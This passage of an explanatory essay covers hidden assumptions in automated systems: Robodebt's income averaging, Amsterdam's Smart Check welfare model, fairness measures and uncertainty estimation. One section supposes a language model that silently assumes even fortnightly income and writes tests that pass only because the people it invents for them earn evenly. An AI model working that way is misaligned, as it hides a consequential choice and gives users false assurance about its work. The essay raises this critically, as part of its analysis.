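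For years the Department of Human Services had compared tax records with the income that people on benefits declared. It picked out about 20,000 files a year with large mismatches and strong signs of overpayment. An officer read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under the new scheme, a mismatch was no longer just a reason to investigate but enough to create a debt, unless the person could disprove it. The government set out to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and expected the package of measures that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

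The procedure had five steps.

1. Take the income that an employer had reported to the tax office for a person.
2. Divide it evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer gave, which was often the whole tax year.
3. Compare the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Ask the person to explain any difference online.
5. If the person did not reply, did not explain the difference or confirmed the employer's figures, treat the average as real income and demand the "overpayment" back.

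Australian law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so that they got help when they had little or nothing. Dividing a person's yearly earnings by the number of fortnights gives that figure only if they earned the same amount in each one.

Under a hypothetical rule, a person's benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. Two people each earn A$26,000 in a year, and both declare their income honestly.

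| | Works all year | Works half the year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income in the tax record | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Actual income | A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights | A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then nothing for 13 |
| Benefits | Reduced by A$450 in all 26 fortnights | Paid in full in the last 13 fortnights |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 a fortnight | A$1,000 a fortnight |
| Alleged debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

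For the second person, the system assigns A$1,000 of income to each fortnight in which they earned nothing. It concludes that their benefits should have been lower by

$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 100) = 13 \times 450 = \text{A\$}5{,}850.$$

The whole debt is false. The scheme could also add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the demand to A$6,435. The tax record contains the same number for both people, so it can't be used to tell them apart, however carefully it is processed. Payslips could be used, as could exact dates of employment, since dividing A$26,000 by 13 gives the right answer here. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

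Defenders of the scheme replied that averaging was only a last resort, for people who had not taken the chance to correct the figures. If so, the scheme depended on people with uneven earnings being able to correct them, rather than on everyone earning evenly. That in turn rested on further assumptions about letters, payslips and websites.

| What the scheme relied on | What the department knew or could have found out |
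|---|---|
| Letters reach people who can answer them | In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact |
| People can prove what they earned years ago | The department's own website told them to keep payslips for six months |
| People who confirm a yearly total accept the debt that follows | The system gave them no warning that it would average the total |
| Old mismatches hide large unpaid debts | Officers had probably already recovered most of the money by reviewing the worst files |

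Averaging, the "last resort", turned out to be the usual result. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 76 per cent of people who had used the online version had debts based on averaging, 99,404 people in all. Someone who had worked for half the year could be given such a debt after honestly confirming the employer's name and the total.

All of this was easy to foresee. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) points out that many people on benefits have casual, part-time or intermittent work, and that this should have been obvious to those in charge. In an article for Austaxpolicy, an expert who reported to the inquiry gives the example of students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year. A student who starts full-time work after graduating therefore has a very uneven income over that tax year. The designers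 consulted no outside welfare groups. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, quotes the inquiry's commissioner on "how little thought was given to how it would affect welfare recipients".

### An assumption that people had already questioned

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, questioned the assumption behind Robodebt in late 2014, before the scheme existed. They advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A policy adviser warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, ministers were told in a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary.

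The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the inquiry and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One official intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared. In 2017, the other intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The commission cleared the remaining four of corrupt conduct.

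The Ombudsman's investigation shows how a check on $S$ can be mistaken for a check on $K$. He examined the scheme's business rules and reported in April 2017 that the scheme raised accurate debts "based on the available information". For the half-year worker, that information was a yearly total, and A$5,850 is accurately calculated from it. He decided not to address in his report whether the law allowed averaging at all. For two years afterwards, ministers and officials cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

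Other warnings failed to stop it. Members of the appeals tribunal cancelled individual debts because an average could not prove what anyone had earned. The department corrected those cases and carried on, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish the decisions. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible, and officials never had it completed. The government did not stop using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, after two people had challenged their debts in court and the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, had rejected the method.

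Writing this assumption down was not enough, because other people kept it from those making the decision. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that the agencies document the basis for their assumptions in measures like this one and give the documents to the finance department, so that officials there can test them. It also recommends that the government consult welfare groups and front-line staff before changing the system, and publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them.

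The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It promised to cancel the debts and refund the money. In 2021 the Federal Court also approved a settlement of A$112 million. The judge at the time saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder was more likely.

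After evidence from the inquiry reopened the case, the claimants' lawyers added a claim of misfeasance in public office, which concerns officials who knowingly or recklessly abuse their powers. On 23 June 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the federal judge Beach (2026) set aside the earlier settlement orders and approved a further A$475 million in compensation. Rowland had announced for the government, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, that this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Beach noted many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the new settlement also covers people who suffered a psychiatric illness because of such a death. The claimants' lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, according to Services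 Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

### How practitioners handle assumptions

Assumptions also get lost on teams where nobody is hiding anything. For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025), Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues interviewed 22 people who work with machine learning, for about an hour each. Thirteen were engineers or data scientists, five were managers, and the rest included designers, ethicists and academics. Ten worked for technology companies. The researchers asked participants how they recognise and deal with assumptions, then had them comment on passages from the documentation of three large language models, PaLM 2, BLOOM and Llama 2.

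The participants did not agree on what an assumption is. Some saw it as a fixed starting point outside the technical work. For one developer, the most basic assumption was that numbers can model human behaviour, because without it there would be no work to do. Starting points like this tended to become requirements once someone with authority approved them, or were listed as limitations. Other participants tied assumptions to particular steps in their work. One scientist's team treats an empty field in the data as simply empty. That assumption is easier to check, because the team can ask whether a field is sometimes empty because nobody asked the patient the question. But the scientist said the team did not have the capacity to check everything.

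They usually looked for assumptions only after a result surprised them. A technical lead described a model that performed so much better than expected that the team searched for data leakage, meaning information about the answer in the inputs. This habit catches faults that produce a surprising score, but it would have missed the one in the health-cost software, because that software predicted cost accurately.

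Formal tools were of limited help. Some teams keep "assumption trackers", but one participant said these record little more than a short description of each assumption and who is responsible for dealing with it, and rarely why it was made. A designer who worked with state organisations described a risk questionnaire that ended with a plan for controlling the risks it identified. Staff objected that a team could propose a dreadful system and still pass by promising to mitigate the harm.

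Attempts to remove one ambiguity can create another. An ML scientist knew that users would wrongly see a real difference between confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.97. The scientist replaced the scores with "high", "medium" and "low", but users then had to guess what "high" meant.

Documentation had similar problems. Another technical lead rewrote assumptions several times to make them clear and simple, and later could not remember the reasoning behind them. A lead data scientist went straight to a language model's technical documents and benchmarks and treated its safety reports as "terms and conditions". An assumption that a safety team had written down might therefore never reach the person building on the model.

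Mothilal and colleagues propose recording each assumption as a premise, together with the target it is supposed to support, which is close to asking which $R$ a given $K$ is for. They try this on a form about PaLM 2, in which the developers answered "No" when asked whether they had prioritised the perspectives of any group of annotators, the people who label or rate data. If the target was inclusive hiring, the answer relies on an idea of what an inclusive group is and on the belief that doing nothing is better than adjusting who takes part. It also relies on the plain domain assumption that hiring stays inclusive when no group gets priority, which would be false if, for example, the job advertisement reached only people on one website.

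The researchers selected a small sample from 52 volunteers based on experience, so the interviews cannot show how common these habits are. Asking people directly about their assumptions also misses the ones they are unaware of. The researchers added the documentation exercise to address this, though they picked the passages themselves.

### Planning for an assumption to fail

Assumption-based planning is a way to examine a plan's assumptions before a surprise exposes them. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed it for the US Army, whose plans have to last for years as the world changes. It has five steps.

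1. Find the assumptions that carry the plan. One way is to suppose that an assumption is false and ask whether the plan would have to change significantly.
2. Judge which of these could plausibly fail during the life of the plan.
3. Choose *signposts*, which are events or measurements that would warn of a failure.
4. Take shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

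Once averaging had become the default, Robodebt depended mostly on the assumption that people would answer the letters. The share who replied could have been a signpost. If the department had decided beforehand to suspend automatic debts whenever fewer than, say, 90 per cent replied, the 40 per cent reply rate in the pilots would have halted the scheme before its full launch. Including a telephone number in the letters would have been a shaping action, but the department deliberately left it out to push people online. A hedge would have been to demand no money without payslips or an employer's confirmation. The old manual reviews did roughly this, and their cost explains why they covered so few files.

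Dewar's planners worried mainly about assumptions that might become false later, but the even-income assumption was false from the first day. So designers also have to ask in the second step whether each assumption is true now, and for whom. The method also depends on somebody naming the assumption and on somebody having the authority to act when a signpost shows that it is failing, because warnings alone may not be enough, as 
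Robodebt continued despite plenty of them.

### Gaps that a language model fills by guessing

A request for a large language model to write a program is also a specification, usually a short one. Suppose an official types, "Compare each person's tax record with the income they declared, and list what they owe." The official hasn't said how to compare the yearly figure in the tax record with income declared fortnightly. Dividing the yearly figure by 26 is an easy way to get a program that runs.

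The model could make that choice silently, make it and point it out, or ask first. Making it silently is the riskiest option, because an assumption about millions of people's working lives then sits in half a line of code that the official may never read. If the model also writes the tests, and the person it invents for them earns the same amount every fortnight, the program will pass them all.

Asking takes time, so a model that queried every detail would be useless. A simple calculation shows when a question is worth it. Let $p$ be the chance that the guess is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is, and $c$ the cost of asking. Provided that the answer settles the matter, asking pays when

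$$p \times L > c.$$

If a guess has a 10 per cent chance ($p$) of causing two hours of repair work ($L$), it adds 12 minutes of work on average, so a question that takes five minutes is worth asking. Small doubts also add up. If a request has eight separate gaps and the model guesses each correctly nine times out of ten, independently of the others, it gets all eight right only 43 per cent of the time ($0.9^8 \approx 0.43$). The decision to ask depends on the model's estimate of $p$, which may be wrong. A model that has not considered people who work for half the year in effect sets $p$ to zero, so it will not ask about them, however large $L$ is.

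Developers can test how a model handles missing information by deleting one important detail from some fully specified tasks and counting how often the model asks, guesses openly or guesses silently. The complete versions need to stay in the test, because otherwise a model that always asks would get a perfect score. To measure how much asking helps, developers compare the model's success rates when it has the full instruction, when the detail is missing, and when the missing detail is supplied in answer to a question. If these rates were a hypothetical 80, 50 and 70 per cent, asking would recover two thirds of the loss caused by the missing detail. It also helps to vary what the missing detail would have been, so that half the imaginary users want one thing and half want another. Otherwise a model whose usual guess happens to match the hidden answer will appear to have understood the task.

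A model that asks about its assumptions still depends on the person who answers. "Shall I divide the yearly income by 26?" sounds like a technical detail, and an official in a hurry will say yes. "Should a person who worked for six months and then lost their job owe money for the six months without work?" concerns the same line of code, but is much harder to approve without thinking. The official may still not know how many people are in that situation, or whether they could find their payslips. Those people would know, but they are not part of the conversation.

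## When the people affected disagree about the problem

Consulting everyone affected may still not settle what a system should do. Suppose the hospital's nurses want to visit patients who are struggling at home, its managers want to keep patients from returning to the hospital, and some patients don't want a computer to score them. They could all know the same facts and still disagree. The analysts can estimate how many people each list of visits would help, but they can't determine from the records what the visits should be for.

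*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) separates two conditions that designers easily confuse. *Normative uncertainty* is uncertainty about features of the setting that a system has to learn in order to behave as well as possible. *Normative indeterminacy* is the lack of any agreed standard for the setting, which leaves the specification incomplete. If the hospital had decided to visit the patients who would feel safest with a visit, it would be uncertain which patients those are, but it could ask them. While nurses and managers disagree about the purpose of the visits, a model has no agreed answer to learn.

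One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that everybody knew every consequence of every option. Any remaining disagreement would be indeterminacy. Most real disputes involve both. A trial might change the mind of a nurse who opposes the score because she thinks it misses lonely patients, but it would not persuade a nurse who thinks it disrespectful to rank patients by computer.

### Three explanations of a blurred line

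Dobbe and colleagues treat indeterminacy as a result of vagueness, which philosophers often introduce with a heap of sand. If someone removes one grain at a time, no single removal seems to turn the heap into something else, yet eventually the heap is gone. They connect three explanations of this puzzle with three kinds of feedback on AI systems.

- *Epistemicism* holds that an exact number of grains makes a heap, even if nobody knows it. People who think of values this way look for the hidden answer, so they favour *preference learning*, which means working out what people want from what they do. This works badly where behaviour leaves few traces, or where people would object to being watched so closely.
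- *Ontic incomparabilism* holds that no such number exists, and that knowing everything about the universe would not supply one. Applied to values, it implies that no scheme can rank them all. Its supporters favour *refusal*, the outright rejection of a specification, though Dobbe and colleagues doubt that refusal alone leads to anything better.
- *Semantic indeterminism* holds that a heap is whatever a community agrees to call one, so Persians and Romans could draw different lines without either being wrong. The matching feedback is a check for *equitable outcomes*, using some definition of fairness. Somebody still has to choose the definition, which hands the disagreement back to designers or stakeholders.

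These philosophical views match AI practice only loosely. Mark Zuckerberg bet that a mathematical law governs whom we all care about. The 2021 paper uses this remark as an example of epistemicism, but an earlier version, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020), used it to illustrate semantic indeterminacy. Also, not every conflict of values involves vagueness. Nurses and managers can agree exactly on what counts as a return to hospital and still disagree about whether to base visits on it.

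The comparison is more useful for showing what each kind of feedback misses. The hospital learns something about patients' preferences by recording who accepts a visit. But a patient who welcomes the nurse and objects to the scoring can't express that objection by accepting the visit.

### Options on a par

A choice can be hard even for one person who has all the facts. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be *on a par*. Such options are comparable in importance but very different in kind, and they are not equal even though neither is better.

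Suppose a nurse could spend the month preventing ten returns to hospital or comforting ten patients who are dying at home, and the managers cannot say that either is better. They would probably be just as torn if the nurse could prevent eleven returns instead of ten, but if the two options had been exactly equal, that slight improvement would have settled the matter.

A single numerical score cannot represent this. Let $A$ be preventing ten returns, $A^+$ preventing eleven, and $B$ comforting the dying. A score $u$ gives each option a number, and if neither of two options is better, their numbers have to be equal. So

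$$u(A) = u(B) \quad\text{and}\quad u(A^+) = u(B), \quad\text{which gives}\quad u(A^+) = u(A).$$

But everyone agrees that $A^+$ is better than $A$. Designers who train a system to increase one number therefore have to rank the options more finely than the managers do.

An epistemicist can reasonably reply that $B$ may have an exact value and the managers are only unsure what it is. If their uncertainty about it is larger than the value of one prevented return, they will hesitate in the same way. Their hesitation therefore fits both accounts, and the case for parity depends on whether one finds it believable that an exact rate of exchange exists.

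Chang thinks that people choosing between options on a par can create a reason for one by committing to it. A hospital might decide to be the kind of place that looks after the dying, and would then have a reason to send the nurse there. Dobbe and colleagues extend the idea from one person to groups of stakeholders, and acknowledge that Chang did not develop it for that purpose. The extension changes a good deal, because patients would live with the result of a commitment that managers made for them. This is why Dobbe and colleagues want people to be able to object throughout a system's development. They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who regards dissent as a sign that a rule may need changing.

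### Four stages and their dilemmas

*Hard Choices* divides development into four stages that teams return to repeatedly, with a dilemma at each.

1. *Sociotechnical specification* means deciding what the system is for and who has a say. The dilemma is *inclusion or resolution*. Consulting more people makes the decision more legitimate, but makes it harder to end up with requirements that somebody can build. Dobbe and colleagues suggest settling in advance only the disagreements that would stop the system from working, and leaving the rest for stakeholders to judge as they arise.
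2. *Featurisation* means choosing what the model can represent. An *underfeaturised* model leaves out something that people may want to argue about, such as whether a patient lives alone. A *misfeaturised* model includes something in a form that closes off objections, for example by recording living alone as a "risk" when the patient prefers it. If people still object, the team should be free not to build the system.
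3. *Optimisation* means fitting the model and deciding whether it is good enough. Here the team has to divide its effort between *verification* and *validation*. Dobbe and colleagues swap Boehm's slogans for the two, so readers have to reverse them to match standard usage.
4. *Integration* means putting the system to use. The dilemma is *exit or voice*, terms that go back to the economist Albert Hirschman. People can exit if they can stop using the system without being penalised for it. They have voice if they can raise concerns and get a serious response.

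Some of these pairs can be combined. A hospital can check its model against both the specification and the ward, and it can let patients opt out as well as complain. The options in each pair mostly compete for time and money, and Dobbe and colleagues call for both exit and voice. The framework is conceptual, and they have not compared projects that used it with projects that did not.

### One test of Rekognition, two assumed uses

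The 2020 version of the paper applies these ideas to a dispute about Rekognition, image-searching software sold by Amazon's cloud business. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, compiled a set of public arrest photographs and used Rekognition to look for matches with members of Congress. It reported 28 false matches, of which a disproportionate 40 per cent were people of colour, and concluded that the software was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold, the score above which the software reports a match, lower than the company recommended for such a serious task. A lower threshold produces more false matches.

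Amazon and the ACLU could both be right about the software, because they assumed different people would be using it. Amazon assumed a customer under contract who would read the guidance and adjust the threshold to the task. The ACLU was thinking of police officers who might not do so, and of members of the public who had signed no contract. Dobbe and colleagues write that Amazon defined protection by its private agreements, while the ACLU defined it by what the public is owed.

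Part of this dispute is uncertainty that research could reduce. Researchers could measure how many false matches remain at the recommended setting and find out which settings police forces use. They could also examine the ACLU's set of photographs, which may have contributed to the errors and which the ACLU had not explained in detail how it built. But measurements can't settle how many wrongful matches are acceptable, or whether the engineers or the officials who run the system should answer for them. Some critics would object to the software even if it never made a mistake. Luke Stark, whom the paper cites, argues that the ability to rank faces on a large scale pushes any institution towards discrimination, and that regulation should ban almost all uses of such tools.

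### Amsterdam's Smart Check

People who apply for welfare have no rival office to go to, so exit is not realistic. Amsterdam made a serious attempt to offer them voice. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit people at home, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by journalists from three organisations, the city followed more or less every recommendation for developing AI responsibly.

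The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits, to calculate a risk score. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find real problems in a higher share of them. It estimated this would spare up to 125 people from debt collection, and save the city €2.4 million a year.

In the autumn of 2021, about two years after work began, staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. After two more meetings, in March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. According to the city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. It also thought the city was processing too much personal data to catch a small number of irregular applications, and was using algorithms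 on citizens without transparency or democratic control. In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at only about 3 per cent.

The developers removed age and other variables that might discriminate, took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly, and continued the project. They had acted on the objections they could turn into changes to the model. The council mainly objected to scoring applicants at all, which changing the inputs could not resolve. In the terms of *Hard Choices*, the city had treated an indeterminate question as an uncertain one.

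### Choosing what counts as fair

Even whether the model was biased depended on the standard used. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' technical account of the investigation, compares several measures of fairness for the city's original model, which flagged welfare applications to be investigated.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
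|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Chance of a flag for someone whose application is sound | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants are worse off on every measure except the share of flags that are wrong, which is higher for Dutch applicants. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who are wrongly flagged, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigation.

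This standard conflicts with giving everyone with a sound application the same chance of not being flagged. The figures imply that about 53 in every 100 Dutch applications were sound, against 40 in every 100 non-Dutch ones. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15 in every 100 applicants from each group. A Dutch applicant with a sound application would then have a $15/53 \approx 28$ per cent chance of being flagged, and a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would have a $15/40 \approx 37$ per cent chance. More data would make these percentages more precise, but would not show which inequality matters more. The city also admitted that its judgements about which past applications had deserved investigation were partly subjective.

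The first tests, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, had no consequences for applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. The developers then retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases of Western applicants who had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. The nationality gap almost disappeared, but by another measure the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

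### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations mostly went up, while the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

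The extra investigations probably happened because the developers set the cut-off too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but the low cut-off does not explain why the bias changed direction.

The city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. According to it, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Both accounts have weaknesses. Privacy law prevented the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests, and it could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse also notes that the model replaced the usual screening during the pilot, so there are no caseworkers' decisions from the same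 months to compare it with. The journalists' account is easier to check because they published the totals behind their findings, while the city's gives no figures. *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists it as out of use but still contains the city's claim from before the pilot that the model judges applications better than staff do.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The project's manager had wanted about another year of testing. The elected city council had learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. The following April, the council agreed to end the project.

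Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose own bias the city had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this difficult to accept because going back also meant choosing a biased process. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and replied that the council had always said so. She and other advocates had wanted the city to deal with the cost of living, burdensome paperwork and its own distrust of applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

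### Whether consultation changes a specification

Amsterdam provides good evidence that consultation can change a model's inputs, because the city and the journalists agree that the developers removed variables after hearing from the Participation Council. The evidence that consultation can change the problem is weaker. The city describes participation as crucial and notes that the politicians who ended the project shared the council's concerns. But the city continued for 20 months after the council told it to stop, and the reason it gave for stopping was the bias in the pilot. If the pilot had shown no bias, the city might well have gone ahead, even though the council's objection to scoring applicants would have been just as strong. Amsterdam is also only one case, and the city took unusual care, so consultation may achieve less elsewhere.

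The timing of De Zwart's suggestion probably mattered. By the autumn of 2021, the team had spent two years on a model for choosing whom to investigate. The suggestion would have required a different target, different records and different people to predict for, and dropping a variable was much easier than starting again.

Supporters of preference learning can reply that a model does not have to assume that people agree. It could predict the views of recipients, caseworkers and taxpayers separately and report where they conflict, which would be more informative than an average. But the city still has to decide whether to run the system. Suppose the model correctly predicts that 60 per cent of all residents support Smart Check and 90 per cent of benefit recipients oppose it. A vote of all residents would approve the system, but a veto for the people it scores would stop it. Better predictions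 won't help anyone choose between these rules, because both already use the same accurate ones. Designers could also predict which rule people would accept after discussing it, but they would have to decide who takes part in the imaginary discussion, and people would not have consented just because the model predicted they would.

Following the advice of the people consulted can cost much more than consulting them. Amsterdam's three meetings with the Participation Council were a cheap part of a project that cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. But if the model had worked as well as the city hoped, taking the council's advice to stop in 2022 would have meant giving up the expected savings and leaving people with debts that the model could have prevented. The pilot suggests that these benefits were unlikely, but nobody knew that in 2022.

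The people consulted may also not represent everyone affected. The Participation Council had at most 15 members, while about 35,000 people in Amsterdam were on welfare at the end of 2024. Van der Vliet recalled that everyone was against the plan. A small group can be informative if its members are chosen at random. If one in five recipients had supported Smart Check, a random group of 15 would have contained no supporters only about 4 per cent of the time ($0.8^{15} \approx 0.035$). But the council's members were representatives and campaigners, some with decades of experience of the welfare system's failures. They may have been more hostile than the average recipient, or better at seeing what could go wrong, and we can't tell which by counting their opinions.

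Whoever sets up a consultation also influences who is consulted. The municipality of Amsterdam withdrew the rules under which the Participation Council existed, in a decision based on a December 2023 proposal (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The timing does not show that the decision was connected to Smart Check. Under the published rules for an advisory council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), a selection committee nominates replacements when members leave. The city's executive chooses half of the committee, and sitting members make up the other half. Former members of the Participation Council cannot be appointed.

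## Measuring uncertainty once a model has been chosen

Once an organisation has chosen what to predict and which kind of model to use, its analysts have good tools for measuring the remaining uncertainty. Most of these tools start from a formula that splits a model's average squared error into noise, bias and variance.

### Splitting the error into three parts

Let $f(x)$ be the true average outcome for cases with inputs $x$, and let $\sigma^2(x)$ be the variance of outcomes around that average. Analysts train a model $\hat f$ on one sample. Another sample or another training run would have given a slightly different model, so the prediction $\hat f(x)$ varies around a mean of its own, $\bar f(x)$. For a new outcome $y$, the expected squared error is

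$$E\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(\bar f(x)-f(x)\big)^2 + E\big[(\hat f(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big].$$

The three terms are noise, squared model bias, and variance, which measures estimation uncertainty. The formula comes from writing the error as $(y-f)+(f-\bar f)+(\bar f-\hat f)$, squaring it, and averaging. The cross terms average to zero because the noise in a new outcome is independent of the training sample and the deviations of $\hat f$ from its mean cancel out.

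Analysts can estimate the left-hand side by testing the model on new records. Splitting that estimate into its parts is harder, because two of the terms contain $f$, which nobody observes.

### A straight line through a curve

Suppose that the truth is $y = x^2$ plus noise with a variance of 0.01, that $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and that an analyst fits a straight line. The curve is symmetric, so tilting the line gains nothing overall. The best line is flat, at the average height of the curve, 1/3. It is too high in the middle and too low at both ends, and its average squared bias is

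$$E\big[(x^2-\tfrac13)^2\big] = \tfrac15-\tfrac19 = \tfrac{4}{45} \approx 0.089.$$

The analyst estimates the noise variance in the usual way, from the squared distances between the points and the line. This gives about 0.01 + 0.089 = 0.099, about ten times the true value of 0.01, because the calculation counts the bend in the curve as random scatter.

The *standard error* of a prediction is roughly how much the prediction would typically change with another sample. For this line, with $n$ points, the textbook formula gives about $\sqrt{0.099\,(1+3x^2)/n}$.

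| At $x = 1$ | 100 points | 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted average | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| True average | 1 | 1 |
| Error | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Standard error | 0.06 | 0.006 |

With 100 points, the truth is about 10 standard errors from the prediction. With 10,000 points, it is more than 100 standard errors away, because the standard error has shrunk while the prediction has hardly changed. The textbook formula for the standard error also assumes that the line is right. If the analyst repeatedly drew 100 new points and refitted the line, the prediction at $x = 1$ would actually vary by about 0.074, which is still only a ninth of the distance between the prediction and the truth.

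Adding an $x^2$ term removes the bias. The estimated noise falls to about 0.01, and the standard error at $x = 1$ with 100 points is 0.03, which is now a reasonable estimate of the actual error. Adding terms would not help if $y$ were the wrong quantity to predict.

The line's average squared error on new points is about 0.099, as the analyst expected, so a single test score would not have exposed the problem. Plotting the errors against $x$ would reveal the curve, and such checks can often expose a wrong model class.

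### Reading uncertainty from disagreement

Neural networks have no simple formula for the standard error, so researchers usually fit several models and measure how much their predictions differ. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to do this. *Bayesian methods* start with a *prior*, which gives every setting of the weights a plausibility before anyone looks at the data. The data then raise the plausibility of settings that explain them well, which gives the *posterior*. The prediction is an average over all the settings, weighted by the posterior, and the spread of predictions among plausible settings measures the uncertainty. An *ensemble* is a collection of separately trained models, and the spread of their predictions also measures the uncertainty.

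A *deep ensemble* consists of copies of one neural network, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, calls it the de facto gold standard, though its advantage narrows once researchers properly calibrate the individual networks. Each network $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the total uncertainty is

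$$\text{average of the } \sigma_m^2 \;+\; \text{variance of the } \mu_m.$$

Analysts read the average of the networks' predicted variances as noise and the variance between their predictions as epistemic uncertainty. If three networks predict hospital stays of 4, 5 and 6 days for a patient, each with a noise variance of 2, the disagreement between them adds $(1+0+1)/3 \approx 0.67$, for a total variance of 2.67.

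This method fails on the straight-line problem. Least squares has only one best line, so ten training runs on the same data produce ten identical lines. Their disagreement at $x = 1$ is zero, although their error there is 0.67. As Kato and colleagues point out, the members of an ensemble usually come from the same model class, so their disagreement does not measure misspecification.

Neural networks trained from different random starting weights end up with different final weights, but researchers dispute whether the resulting disagreement between their predictions measures ignorance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses two idealised cases. If the training objective determines the predictions, the disagreement collapses. Otherwise, it is left over from the starting weights, and its size depends on a training setting. Real ensembles fall somewhere in between.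 *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found the collapse in practice when it tested networks that learn from data about connected things such as roads. They barely disagreed even on unfamiliar data where their errors grew.

Analysts also classify the disagreement differently depending on how they use the models. Suppose one model gives a patient a 10 per cent chance of returning to hospital and another gives 30 per cent. If the hospital intends to pick one model, the gap is uncertainty about which to pick. But if it uses their average, 20 per cent, as a single model, the gap becomes part of that model's noise, as *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) shows.

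Disagreement between models is still a useful warning. Bhatt and colleagues show an ensemble whose predictions diverge where the data are sparse, and a hospital could send such cases to a doctor. Agreement is a much weaker sign that a prediction is reliable, since the models may all be making the same mistake.

### Growing confidence in the least wrong model

More data can make a Bayesian method certain of something false. Suppose a gambler considers only two possibilities for a coin, that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time or 80 per cent. The coin is actually fair. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the evidence favours the 60 per cent hypothesis by

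$$\left(\frac{0.6\times0.4}{0.8\times0.2}\right)^{50} = 1.5^{50} \approx 640 \text{ million to one}.$$

Bayes' rule has worked correctly here, since 60 per cent is closer to the truth than 80. But the posterior probability of the 60 per cent hypothesis is almost 1, even though the hypothesis is false.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general result of this kind. Under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on a limited set of models, even if none of them is true. Later writers usually describe this set as the models with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth,

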